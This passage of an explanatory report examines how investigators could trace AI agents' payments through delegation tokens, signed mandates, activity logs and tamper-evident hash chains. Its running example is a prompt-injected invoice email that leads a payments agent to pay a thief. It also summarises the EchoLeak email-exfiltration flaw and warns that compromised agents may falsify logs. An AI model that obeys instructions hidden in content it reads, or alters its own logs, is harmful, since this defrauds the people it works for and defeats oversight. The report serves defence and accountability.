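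The other changes were mainly about money. The SEC estimated in 2016 that CAT would cost about $56 million a year, but the original budget for 2025 was over $248 million. In 2024 CAT took in 154 trillion events, about ten times the volume expected in the original plan. In March 2026 the SEC allowed the deletion of data older than three years, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). That could matter in slow cases, since the authorities charged Sarao almost five years after the crash.

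In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over CAT from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that firms would have to keep most business clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards, or within one second for manual orders, and keep logs of their clock checks for at least three years. The public has until 25 January 2027 to comment. Accurate clocks would also help people investigating agents, who often need to know whether an agent read an email before or after it prepared a payment.

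### Knight Capital: the cause was in the deployment records

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of US share trading, lost more than $460 million because of an error in its order router. The router split each customer order, called a parent order, into child orders for the exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the loss to Power Peg, old code that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted the shares already received for each parent order, and did not check whether Power Peg still worked without it.

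In July 2012 Knight installed new code on the router to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors. The code reused a flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check, and nobody noticed. When the market opened on 1 August, orders carrying the flag reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders because it received no signal that the parent orders were complete.

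The router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it had not meant to sell. Its staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was correctly installed, which started Power Peg on those as well. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but the firm had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them.

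Order-level records could have connected each of the 4 million trades to a customer's parent order. Customers had placed 212 orders, and the router's authority ended when it had filled them. An investigator could show that the router exceeded its authority by adding up the shares it traded and comparing the total with the shares ordered. Explaining why it did so required evidence of what was on each server, how the code had changed since 2003, and who had installed what in July. The account in which Knight held unmatched trades was less useful, because it mixed positions from several sources and staff couldn't quickly tell where the new ones came from.

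The SEC mentions the technician but doesn't name them. It held Knight responsible for inadequate controls, and the firm paid $12 million to settle without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC describes this as its first enforcement action under its rule on risk controls for brokers with market access (SEC, 2013).

The Knight investigators could also read in the router's code that the flag started Power Peg and that Power Peg had no working counter. They would lack this advantage with an AI agent, because no line of code explains why a language model treated a sentence in an invoice as an instruction. Deployment and version records would still be worth keeping for agents, because they can show that the company changed a filter or a model the day before an incident.

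### Who requested, approved, executed and recorded it

Forensic accountants, who reconstruct transactions in fraud cases and disputes, usually start by distinguishing four duties: requesting a payment, approving it, releasing the money and entering it in the books. Companies assign these duties to different people so that a thief needs an accomplice, which also gives investigators several independent records to compare. The EU's rules on automated trading firms also include a separation of tasks, meant to reduce dependence on a single person or unit.

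Companies also set written limits on approval. A manager might approve invoices up to $5,000 and a director up to $50,000, with two signatures required above that. The document that sets the limits is a record of authority, and investigators can use it to check whether the accounts manager was entitled to give the instruction at all. Because people try to get around limits, accountants also look for clusters of payments just below a threshold and for large invoices split in two.

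| Duty | In a conventional accounts office | In the invoice theft |
|---|---|---|
| Request | A department submits an invoice for goods it received | The coordinating agent takes invoices from the inbox |
| Approve | A manager approves that invoice | The manager approved every invoice under $5,000 in advance |
| Execute | A clerk releases the payment | The payments agent uses the company's credential |
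| Record | A bookkeeper enters it, and a colleague checks the bank statement | Often the same software |

The agents have merged duties that used to belong to different people, which has eliminated some of the independent records. Giving each duty to a different agent would restore less independence than it seems to, because two agents built on the same model and reading the same invoice could easily make the same mistake. Two employees are unlikely to both believe a forged letter if one of them phones the supplier. The conventional rule that someone confirms new bank details with the supplier, using a phone number already on file, would probably have stopped this theft. It would also have left a record of who accepted the new account.

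### When handing over access counts as authorisation

Regulation E, which implements the US Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, has a simpler test for disputed authority. It covers electronic transfers from personal bank accounts, so it wouldn't apply to the company's $4,800. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the consumer starts without actual authority and that brings the consumer no benefit. It makes a large exception for transfers by anyone the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access, unless the consumer had told the bank that the person's authority was over.

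Suppose a consumer lends a card to a relative to buy $50 of groceries, and the relative spends $400. Under the official commentary, the consumer is fully liable, even though the relative exceeded the authority given. If a robber or fraudster had obtained the card, the transfer would be unauthorised. The bank therefore needs to know who handed over access and whether it was notified before the transfer that the relative's permission had been withdrawn. Ordinary records can prove both, so the bank doesn't need to find out what the consumer told the relative.

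Lawyers disagree about how well this fits AI agents. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) describes disputes between a user and a bank as "largely settled". It says a user who gives credentials to a third party, human or AI, is responsible for the result unless the user had told the bank that the third party's authority was revoked or the bank broke its own security procedures. Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) is less sure, and warns that banks may end up bearing the cost of agents' mistakes. It notes that a bank can be liable for an "incorrect" transfer as well as an unauthorised one. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents banks, also says it is uncertain how the existing rules apply.

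Some of the uncertainty arises because Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and software is neither. A court could treat the agent as the consumer's tool, or treat the company that runs it as the person who received access. Either way, the consumer would probably bear the loss from a simple overspend. Prompt injection is a harder case, because the thief in one sense starts the transfer but never obtains the card or the code, and the consumer never gives the thief anything.

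Regulation E determines who bears a loss, and it works for that purpose because it doesn't depend on most of what an investigator wants to know. A consumer who must pay for an agent's $900 purchase may have asked it for shoes under $200. Neither the bank's notice log nor an operator ID would preserve that request. Preserving it requires recording the person's own instruction and keeping it attached to the payment, which is the purpose of signed payment mandates for AI agents.

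## Signed records that carry a human grant

A digital signature can link a person's instruction to what an agent later does with it. The signer has a pair of linked numbers, a secret key and a public key. Software uses the secret key to compute a signature from a message, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message. If someone changes one character of the message, the check fails, and nobody without the secret key can in practice make a new signature that passes. A valid signature therefore proves that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text. It doesn't prove who that was, that the text is true or that the signer read it, and it doesn't keep the text secret.

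In the invoice theft, the investigator would want a signed copy of the accounts manager's instruction that stayed with the task through every agent until it reached the bank. One published standard covers a small part of this, and many drafts and proposals try to cover the rest.

### Acting as the manager or for the manager

OAuth 2.0 is a widely used standard that lets one online service use a person's account at another without the person's password. For example, a calendar service might read someone's flights from an airline. To do so, it presents a token, which is a block of data, usually signed, that describes what its holder may do.

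*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693; Jones, 2020) extends this to services that pass work on to other services. A service sends the token it received to an authorisation server, which issues a new one for the next service. The standard allows both impersonation and delegation.

Under impersonation, the new token identifies only the original user. If the payments agent used one at the bank, the bank would see the accounts manager and no sign of an agent. Under delegation, the token names the user and also, in an entry called "act" (for actor), whoever is acting for them. A simplified token for the invoice payment might look like this:

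```
{
  "sub": "accounts-manager",
  "scope": "payments",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "coordinating-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost "act" identifies the current actor, and earlier actors are nested inside it, with the earliest one deepest. An investigator who found this token in the bank's log could identify the manager and both agents, instead of seeing only a shared account name.

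A service deciding whether to accept the token, however, must consider only the main entries and the current actor. Jones calls the earlier actors "informational only", so the bank could not refuse the payment on the ground that the coordinating agent should not be involved in payments. The authorisation server also decides whether to name any actor. An exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so cancelling the first doesn't necessarily cancel the second. The token contains only a short label such as "payments", not the manager's actual sentence.

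*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard has no common rules for preserving, extending or validating the chain. It proposes six profiles, which differ partly in how much of the chain each service can see. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to represent the actor in different kinds of token. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the body that publishes internet standards. A draft expires after six months unless its author renews it.

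### A record built around the request

The Human Delegation Provenance protocol keeps the sentence that OAuth leaves out. Dalugoda (2026), in *HDP*, describes a token that the company's system would create when the manager gives the instruction, and that would then travel with the task. The system that creates and signs the token is called the issuer. For the invoice example, the part that records the grant could look like this:

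| Field | Entry | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 0.1 | Which rules apply |
| Token ID | A long random number | Which record this is |
| Issued, expires | 14 September 2026, 09:00; 18 September, 18:00 | The period the manager authorised |
| Session ID | ap-0914 | The piece of work in which the manager gave the instruction |
| Principal | usr_4471 | The manager, under an internal code |
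| Scope: intent | "Pay supplier invoices under $5,000 that are due this week." | The request, in ordinary language |
| Scope: tools and resources | Email reader, bank transfer; inbox, company account | What the agents may use |
| Scope: data, network, storage | Confidential; yes; yes | How sensitive the data is, and whether agents may send data out and save it |
| Scope: maximum hops | 3 | How long the chain may get |
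| Signature | Key name and signature value | The issuer's signature on everything above |

The $5,000 limit appears only in the manager's sentence, because the scope has no field for an amount. The scope also has no field for a payee, although the company could have listed its suppliers' bank accounts as resources. Tools and resources are separate lists, so the record can't show which tool the manager meant for which resource. Dalugoda plans to fix that last problem in a later version.

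Each agent that handles the task then adds a hop. Suppose the payments agent passes its transfers to a third agent, a bank connector, which submits them.

| Hop | Follows | Agent | Time | Action summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 (the manager) | Coordinating agent | 09:02 | List supplier invoices under $5,000 due this week and pass them on for payment |
| 2 | 1 | Payments agent | 09:05 | Pay invoice 1183, $4,800, to account ending 7731 |
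| 3 | 2 | Bank connector | 09:06 | Submit transfer of $4,800 to account ending 7731 |

The signatures lock the entries together. Call the grant G and the three hop entries H1, H2 and H3. The issuer computes:

R = sign(G, with an empty chain)

S1 = sign(R, H1)

S2 = sign(R, H1, S1, H2)

S3 = sign(R, H1, S1, H2, S2, H3)

Every hop signature covers the grant's signature and all the hops before it. In the March 2026 paper, anyone who receives the token runs seven checks in order and rejects it at the first failure:

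1. The version is one the software recognises.
2. The token has not expired.
3. The signature on the grant is valid.
4. The hop numbers have no gaps or duplicates.
5. Every hop signature is valid.
6. The chain is no longer than the maximum.
7. The session ID matches the current session.

Suppose an employee wants to blame the bank connector. On the afternoon of the theft, the employee edits hop 2 so that the payments agent appears to have chosen the supplier's real account, ending 2046. The version is fine and the token hasn't expired. The signature on the grant is still valid because it covers only the grant and an empty chain, and the hops are still numbered 1, 2, 3. The fifth check fails. S1 is valid, but S2 doesn't match the edited text because the issuer computed it from the original text of hop 2. S3 would fail too, since it also covers hop 2.

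If the employee had edited the manager's sentence, the third check would have failed. Deleting hop 2 would have left a gap in the numbering, and the fourth check would have failed.

### From seven checks to five

An investigator who checked this token on 21 September would not reach the signatures, because the second check would reject the token as expired. Rejecting expired tokens makes sense for a bank deciding whether to act on one, but not for someone reconstructing what happened.

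The latest version of the *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026), dated 6 October, drops the expiry and session checks. The other five remain, and the sequence check now also covers the order of the timestamps and the links between hops. An auditor reports late hops or a mismatched session separately, so a record verifies the same way years later. The altered hop in the example now fails the fourth of the five checks.

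This followed a larger change in the token's purpose. A reviewer, Alan Karp, had objected that checking the token before an action would create a second access-control system beside the existing one, with its own weaknesses. Services must now ignore the token when deciding whether to allow an action, and it serves only as a record for anyone who investigates afterwards.

The October version also corrects the March paper's claim that the removal of any hop is detectable. If someone deletes hop 3, the first two hops still pass every check, because no later signature depended on it. Dalugoda suggests that whoever receives a token should record which agent presented it, so that an auditor can compare that agent with the last hop. If the bank connector presents a chain that ends with the payments agent, a hop is missing. But the payments agent could delete its helper's hop and present the token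 itself, and then the presenter would match the last hop.

### What a valid chain leaves open

The scope is a record and doesn't restrict anybody. If the payments agent had sent $48,000, the token could have recorded that accurately and still passed every check. Other software has to stop such a payment. Besanson's SARC, for example, checks an agent's action against declared limits before the action runs. In 50 runs of a simulated purchasing task, no action broke a hard limit when the rules described the limits exactly. A rule on amounts that would stop the $48,000 payment would still let the $4,800 one through.

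Prompt injection is harder to see in the record than the March paper suggested. In that paper, Dalugoda argued that an injected action would either leave a gap in the chain or require a forged signature, but accepted that a genuine agent might record a genuine hop with a misleading summary. The invoice theft is even harder to spot because the summary in hop 2 is accurate. The payments agent did pay $4,800 to the account ending 7731, and the summary reads like that of any legitimate payment. The October version doesn't claim to detect or prevent injection.

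The chain lets an auditor compare the manager's words with each agent's reading of them. Dalugoda gives the example of an intern who goes out for a coffee and returns with a pound of beans. Nobody exceeded their authority, but the request changed along the way. In the invoice theft, an auditor would have to know the supplier's real account number to notice anything wrong.

A summary is also only as reliable as whoever wrote it, so the October version recommends that, where possible, the hops be written by a component outside the agent's control, such as the gateway between the agent and its tools. A gateway's record would be better evidence of which account received the money, but no better than the agent's own summary as evidence of why the agent chose that account.

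A signature on a hop also doesn't prove which agent made the hop. In version 0.1 the issuer signs every hop with its own key and the agents sign nothing, so S2 proves only that the company's system recorded a hop in the payments agent's name. In this example the issuer is also the company under investigation, and an employee with access to the key could rewrite hop 2 and re-sign everything after it. The protocol addresses this with a separately held receipt that contains a fingerprint of the whole token at a certain moment. A receipt kept by the bank would expose the rewriting, but one kept on the company's own server might not.

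Dalugoda plans a future version in which agents can sign their own hops. Issuer signing will stay the default because developers struggled to sign correctly when OAuth 1.0 required it of every client. Even an agent's own key wouldn't show which model was using it. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, propose tying the key to a fingerprint of the model and measurements of its behaviour, so that a swapped model would be detectable.

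Agents can also leave hops out. A coordinating agent might pass its token unchanged to a helper, whose actions then go unrecorded or appear as the coordinator's own. And an agent may hold tokens from two people at once. If the company's other manager, Carol, had started the task and the agent recorded it under the accounts manager's token, every check would pass and the record would implicate the wrong person. The October version forbids this but cannot detect it.

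HDP also records little about how a grant changes over time, and it has no way to revoke a token. If the manager gave a standing instruction in January and withdrew it in June, the January token would look the same in September unless the company had issued a replacement that refers back to it. The same reference field can also mean that a second person jointly approved the task, so without other records an auditor may be unable to tell a second approval from a replacement. A rival draft, the Intent Provenance Protocol, has agents check a list of revoked tokens, every five seconds by default. This gives better evidence of withdrawal, but every agent depends on the list being available.

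None of these signatures shows that the manager was entitled to give the instruction. *Provable Authority* (2026) addresses this by checking an agent's authority against the same record that governs the organisation's human staff. It also reserves each payment against a total limit, so an agent could not get around a $5,000 limit by making twenty payments of $4,800.

A signature can prove that a key delegated authority, but not that the human intended a particular later action. Surapani and colleagues call this the "intent gap" and argue that more cryptography can't close it. Instead, they argue, someone has to ask the person before a consequential action or prove formally that the action falls within the original instruction. For an instruction like "pay supplier invoices under $5,000", formal proof looks hopeless unless someone first defines "supplier" as a list of bank accounts.

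### Grants that the user signs

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) describes a design in which the user signs the delegation. It builds on OpenID Connect, the layer on top of OAuth behind many "sign in with" buttons. The user signs in with an identity provider such as Google, registers the agent there, and then signs a delegation token. This token refers to two other tokens, one identifying the user and one identifying the agent. It also contains the limits of the grant, an expiry time or a way to revoke the grant, and optionally an address where services can log what the agent does.

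A service checks all of this before it lets the agent in, whereas an HDP token is meant to be read afterwards. With such a token, the payment in the invoice theft would still have gone through, but the bank would have known that the accounts manager had authorised this particular agent, and the investigator could have answered the question about the grant from the bank's records alone.

Payment companies are working on a narrower version. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) uses signed documents called mandates. In an earlier version, shoppers who were present signed a mandate for the exact basket and price, while those who wanted something bought later, such as tickets when they went on sale, used a different mandate. In the current version, a shopper who will be absent signs an open mandate, and the agent completes the purchase with a closed one.

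Take the consumer who asked for shoes under $200 and got a bill for $900. According to the payments company Eco, which describes version 0.2 of AP2, the purchase would go roughly like this:

1. The consumer signs an open mandate for shoes costing at most $200. It contains the agent's public key and should expire as soon as the task allows.
2. The agent finds a pair for $180 and signs a closed mandate for that pair with its own key.
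3. The parties that verify the purchase receive both mandates and check the closed one against every limit in the open one.

A closed mandate for $900 would fail at the third step. If something else goes wrong, the investigator has the consumer's limits and the agent's choice as separate documents with separate signatures. That separation probably makes this the most useful record in this section. *Provable Authority* notes that the mandates are tied to the contents of the transaction, so nobody can attach one to a different purchase without detection. It also cites work by Lan and others on preventing the reuse of a mandate when several requests arrive at once.

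AP2 is designed for shops with a checkout, so it may not cover an invoice that arrives by email. It also doesn't rule out prompt injection. A malicious web page could steer a shopping agent to a fake shop selling shoes for $180, and the purchase would still be within the mandate's price limit.

Mastercard developed a related design, Verifiable Intent, with Google. The Universal Commerce Protocol Blog reports that in May 2026 the two companies' designs went to the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that standardised passkeys. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol instead aims to let merchants authenticate the agents that visit them.

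### Which of these exist outside a document

| Design | Status in December 2026 | What an investigator could get from it |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth Token Exchange | IETF standard since January 2020, in use | The user and the current agent, plus earlier agents if the server includes them |
| Actor-chain drafts (Prasad and colleagues; McGuinness) | Internet-Drafts | A more consistent list of agents |
| Human Delegation Provenance | Internet-Draft by one author, with free software | The request, and each recorded agent's reading of it |
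| Authenticated delegation (South and colleagues) | Research proposal | A grant signed by the user and tied to one agent |
| AP2 and Verifiable Intent | AP2 has a published specification; both are with the FIDO Alliance | Under AP2, the user's limits and the agent's final choice |

Signing of any kind is rare among deployed agents, and deployment lags behind the published specifications. PayPal has described how AP2 "could be applied" to its payments, for example by embedding mandates in the messages it already processes, but this is only a plan. HDP's software still follows the previous draft of its specification, including the checks that the October version removed.

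*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes adding delegation chains to OpenID Connect. Despite its title and version number, it is one person's proposal, not a standard. The OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, published a white paper in 2025 that treats delegation between agents as a priority problem, according to Dalugoda. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology was still consulting the public in February 2026.

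*AI Identity* (2026), a survey from April, found no production-ready standard that traces authority through several agents back to a person in a way that every service along the chain can verify. Many drafts have appeared since, and *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (2026) alone cites four other Internet-Drafts on agents' identity or delegation. Having so many competing drafts is itself a problem, because a chain that crosses three companies can be verified from end to end only if all three can read the same format.

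### Stolen keys

Anyone who steals the issuer's key can write a grant in the manager's name that passes every check. Dalugoda treats this as operational security and leaves it out of the protocol's threat model, but recommends keeping keys in secure hardware and recording any that leak, so that an auditor knows which signatures to distrust. But signers set their own timestamps, so a thief could date a forged grant to the week before the key was stolen, and only a receipt held elsewhere would reveal the forgery.

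*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) gives a partial answer for chains that cross between companies. Suppose company A's agent delegates to company B's agent, and someone steals B's key. In an ordinary signed chain, B's entry refers to A's entry and only B signs the link. The thief can therefore attach any action to any of A's visible entries, and A appears to have authorised it. Liu and Yu compared two such designs with a third in which both companies must sign the link. A thief with only B's key always succeeds against the first two designs and has practically no chance against the third.

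The added delay is small. In a test with a small local model, 30 tasks took an average of 813 milliseconds each with the double signatures and 771 without any evidence. But A's system must be online to sign, and if it refuses or doesn't respond, the delegation fails. That could be awkward for agents that run overnight across several firms.

Double signatures don't help within a single company. All three designs accepted a chain in which a thief with one company's key had rewritten that company's own entries. The agents in the invoice example all belong to the manager's employer, so co-signing between them would have added little. Double signatures also don't help if the thief has both companies' keys.

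### Vague grants and unread approvals

A valid signature on "pay the usual invoices" does not make the instruction less vague. South and colleagues think ordinary language is too imprecise to be the only limit on an agent, because people and models can interpret a phrase like "sensitive data" differently. They propose that the user write the instruction in plain words, a model translate it into formal rules, and the user check and approve the rules. In their example, a request for access to the "projectAlpha" folders but not the financial ones becomes a list that explicitly blocks a folder called "financials2023".

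For the accounts manager, the translation might read "pay from the company account, at most $4,999.99 per invoice, due by 18 September, to any account." Seeing "to any account" in writing would have given the manager a chance to object. An investigator could also settle more of the question about scope by comparing the payment with the explicit rules in the record.

The method works better for things people can list, such as folders, accounts and websites, than for open-ended tasks. When the model translates the user's sentence into rules, it may get a rule wrong in a way the user misses, and an attacker who can influence the model may widen the permissions. Rules also go out of date as new folders and suppliers appear. An investigator should have both the original sentence and the rules, to be able to spot a bad translation.

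All of this depends on people reading what they approve. South and colleagues warn of "prompt fatigue", where people who are constantly asked for permission start to grant it without looking. They suggest using fixed rules for routine actions and asking the user only about unusual or sensitive ones. A change of bank details would be a good reason to ask. AP2 requires a "trusted surface", a screen that the parties trust to obtain the user's informed consent before it creates a signed mandate.

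Neither measure can make a signature prove that someone understood the text. It would help an investigator to know exactly what the screen displayed, how long it was open and how many similar requests the person approved that day. A manager who approved forty payments in two minutes did authorise them in the sense that a signature can prove, but those details are much better evidence than the signature of whether the manager noticed the new account number.

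### Who else can read the record

A record that names the person behind every action can also be used to monitor that person. In South and colleagues' design, the identity provider handles the sign-ins, so it could track one user's agents across many services. They suggest giving each service a different pseudonym for the same user. Another option is verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that let the holder reveal only the relevant part and don't require going through one central provider each time. Both take more work to build than a standard sign-in.

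HDP tokens have a different weakness because every agent in the chain can read them. The manager's identity and request could reach outside companies and appear in the ordinary web logs of each server on the way. Dalugoda recommends using an internal code instead of a name and keeping the list of names separately. The audit trail for US share trading handles investors in a similar way.

Removing the manager's details before passing the token on would protect privacy better, but it would break the signature on the grant, so nobody could verify the copy. Dalugoda is considering encrypting those fields so that only the audit system could read them. Data protection law may also entitle people to have their details erased. A company can comply by destroying the entry that links the code to the name, which leaves the chain intact. If the fraud is discovered after that, an investigator would have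 a valid signature on an instruction from usr_4471 but would need another record to identify that person.

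## Activity logs and what deployed agents keep

A signed grant can show what the accounts manager allowed, but it doesn't record the email that steered the payments agent to the thief's account. An investigator would look for that email in the agent's activity log. Researchers have described in some detail what such a log should contain, but outsiders know much less about what companies keep. Some of the most useful records may disappear within a month.

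### Evidence for each kind of cause

Ezell and colleagues trace an incident back from cognitive errors, which are closest to the harm, to system factors and contextual factors. System factors come from how developers built the agent, and contextual factors come from the particular task. System factors include the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) and the scaffolding (ordinary code that carries text between the model and its tools).

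A coding assistant that adds payments to a website could make several cognitive errors. It might overlook existing code, misunderstand subscriptions and so bill customers only once, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive" to describe flaws in an agent's observable behavior, without assuming that the agent has a humanlike mind.

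To test for system factors, an investigator needs the system prompt, the scaffolding's logs and a record of recent changes to the model or the code. To test for contextual factors, the investigator needs the user's prompt, everything the agent read, and details of its tools, including how the agent got access to them and their state before and after, such as the contents of a shopping cart. The model's reasoning text, its actions and the timestamps help with all three kinds of cause. Rerunning the incident also requires the exact model version, its settings and, in serious cases, access to the model itself.

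Good records don't guarantee that investigators can find the cause of an incident. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. Although OpenAI had full access to its own system, it could only suggest that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem.

Outsiders usually have far less information. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract confidential data by sending an email with hidden instructions. Researchers reported it and Microsoft fixed it. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could not tell whether Copilot had failed to distinguish the hidden text from a user's request, or had told them apart and followed the hidden text anyway. To find out, they would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the reasoning text and the change log for Copilot's defences.

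### The incident as a trajectory

A more recent proposal, from September, deals specifically with attacks on agents. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) drew on 23 experts to list what companies should save. They want companies to describe an incident as a trajectory, the whole sequence of steps that led to it. An agent's failure could start with a false note in its memory and end weeks later with a payment, whereas a chatbot's failure may involve only one question and one answer.

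Their list overlaps with the earlier framework but adds every read and write of the agent's memory, all messages between agents, the trust boundaries between components, and the full delegation chain back to whoever started the task. It also covers which tools the agent had and which it used, and how much autonomy the design allowed and how much the agent exercised. In the invoice theft, these entries could show that the payments agent was free to pay any account and that nobody reviewed this payment.

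The table matches the main items from both proposals to the questions about credential, grant, scope and cause. It assumes a company runs its own agent on a model it rents from a provider.

| Record | Question it helps to answer | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompts and messages | Grant, scope, cause | Deploying company; model provider for a limited time; sometimes the user |
| Delegation chain | Grant, scope | Deploying company |
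| Agent's identity and authentication tokens | Credential | Deploying company, tool operator |
| Tool calls, with arguments and responses | Credential, scope | Deploying company, tool operator |
| Account permissions and settings | Credential, scope | User, deploying company, tool operator |
| Emails, web pages and other text the agent read | Cause | Deploying company; the tool operator may have the original |
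| Memory reads and writes | Cause, and scope if the agent stores standing instructions there | Deploying company |
| Reasoning text | Cause, but only as a clue | Model provider; deploying company if the provider shares it |
| System prompt, scaffolding and change logs | Cause, and scope if the prompt sets limits | Deploying company |
| Model version, settings and training records | Cause | Model provider; deploying company for the settings |

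Most of these records help show what happened and why, but only the delegation chain serves mainly to identify the grant of authority.

A log full of working authentication tokens would be worth stealing, so it would probably be safer to save a fingerprint of each token, which identifies the token but can't be used to gain access. A record of actions may also be accurate but hard to interpret. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of a log that records a click on a certain region of a web page, when an investigator needs to know that the click was on the "approve" button.

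### What thirty deployed agents disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides the best public evidence on current practice. The researchers screened 95 candidates and kept 30 general-purpose agents that are publicly available, can work with limited supervision and either attract wide interest or come from a major developer. Twelve are chat applications, five work mainly through a browser or device, and 13 are platforms for automating business tasks. For each agent, the researchers filled in 45 fields from public documents, websites and demonstrations, with a cutoff of 31 December 2025. A second researcher reviewed every entry. The developers had four weeks to correct mistakes, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

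Only one of the 30 agents, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, cryptographically signs its requests to websites. A site can keep the signature as proof that the request came from ChatGPT Agent, but the signature doesn't identify the person who gave the agent the task. Seven of the agents publish stable identifiers and network addresses that a site can check. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser, so a shop's log might look as if a person had visited.

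The Index also covers what users can see of an agent's work. Ten agents show their reasoning and detailed traces of their actions, and six show a summary of their reasoning without detailed tool traces. Twelve either offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a limit. For many of the business platforms, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether a customer can monitor individual runs. This is worrying because at least six of these platforms can start work when an email arrives or a database changes, with no human involved in the task.

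These counts measure what companies disclose, so actual practice could be better or worse. The researchers didn't test the agents, and "none found" in the Index means only that they found no public information. A trace on a user's screen may vanish when the session ends, and a company may keep detailed logs that it doesn't disclose. The Index is almost a year old and leaves out agents that companies use only internally.

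Commercial surveys are weaker evidence. Staufer and colleagues cite a mid-2025 McKinsey survey in which 62% of respondents from 1,993 companies said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. They warn that such figures are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. In any case, a company can experiment with agents without keeping useful logs. The Postman survey on shared credentials also warrants caution because Postman sells tools for managing connections between programs.

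### Thirty days or six years

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps customers' data for very different periods depending on the product. Companies that build their own agents usually reach the model through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send text to the model directly. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, the company deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days, with exceptions for legal requirements, enforcement of its usage policy, separate agreements and services where the customer controls the period. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic can keep data for up to two years after detecting a violation of its policies.

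Anthropic's own agents can leave a much longer record. When an organisation's staff run Claude Code or Cowork on their own machines, Anthropic keeps the session transcripts it stores for six years by default, according to its *API and data retention*. The organisation can set another period. Transcripts of cloud sessions have no default retention period. For consumers, Anthropic promises in *How long do you store my data?* to delete a conversation from its storage systems within 30 days after the user deletes it.

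Some of Anthropic's business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, which Anthropic now labels "Legacy". Under it, Anthropic doesn't store prompts or responses after returning the answer, except where it needs them to comply with the law or combat misuse. It does keep the results of its automated safety checks, so an investigator might learn that a check had flagged something but be unable to read the text that triggered it. OpenAI also offered zero-retention agreements to approved customers in 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues.

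Suppose the payments agent ran on Claude through the API. The theft happened on 14 September, so Anthropic would normally have deleted its copy of the hidden text by mid-October. If the supplier first asked about the missing money in November, the only full record of what the model had read would be the company's own, assuming it had kept one, and the company may have the most to lose from what that record contains.

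### Logs that reveal tampering

A long retention period is of little use if someone can quietly edit the log. Pustozerova and colleagues want companies to store an agent's context and changes to its memory in a form that resists tampering. A common technique for exposing later edits is a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody can in practice find a different text that matches it. In a hash-chained log, each fingerprint also covers the previous one. With three entries, E1 to E3, the software computes:

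F1 = hash(E1)

F2 = hash(F1, E2)

F3 = hash(F2, E3)

Suppose E1 records that the coordinating agent passed on invoice 1183, E2 that the payments agent requested a transfer of $4,800 to the account ending 7731, and E3 that the bank accepted it. An employee later changes 7731 in E2 to 2046, the supplier's real account. When an auditor recomputes the chain, F2 and F3 no longer match the stored values. The auditor would also notice if someone had removed E2 or swapped two entries.

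A hash needs no secret key, however, so an employee with full control of the log could recompute F2 and F3 and leave a chain that looks valid. As with delegation tokens, the remedy is for the company to regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, such as the bank or an auditor. If the bank received the original F3 at 09:10, the rewritten chain would end in a different value and expose the edit. The bank never has to see the entries. Entries made since the last fingerprint was sent can still be changed without detection, so a company that sends one every hour leaves up to an hour of entries unprotected.

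A hash chain doesn't protect against an entry that was false from the start. Suppose compromised software sends the money to 7731 but writes 2046 in the log at 09:05. The entry's fingerprint is computed from the false number, the bank receives a fingerprint based on it at 09:10, and every later check succeeds. The bank's copy proves that nobody has changed the entry since 09:10, which could make the false entry more convincing. The copy also can't reveal a payment that the software never logged. An investigator could catch either problem by comparing the log with an independent record, such as the bank's own entry for the transfer. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may manipulate logs to hide malicious activity, which is another reason to have a separate component write them.

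### Valid tokens that Microsoft never issued

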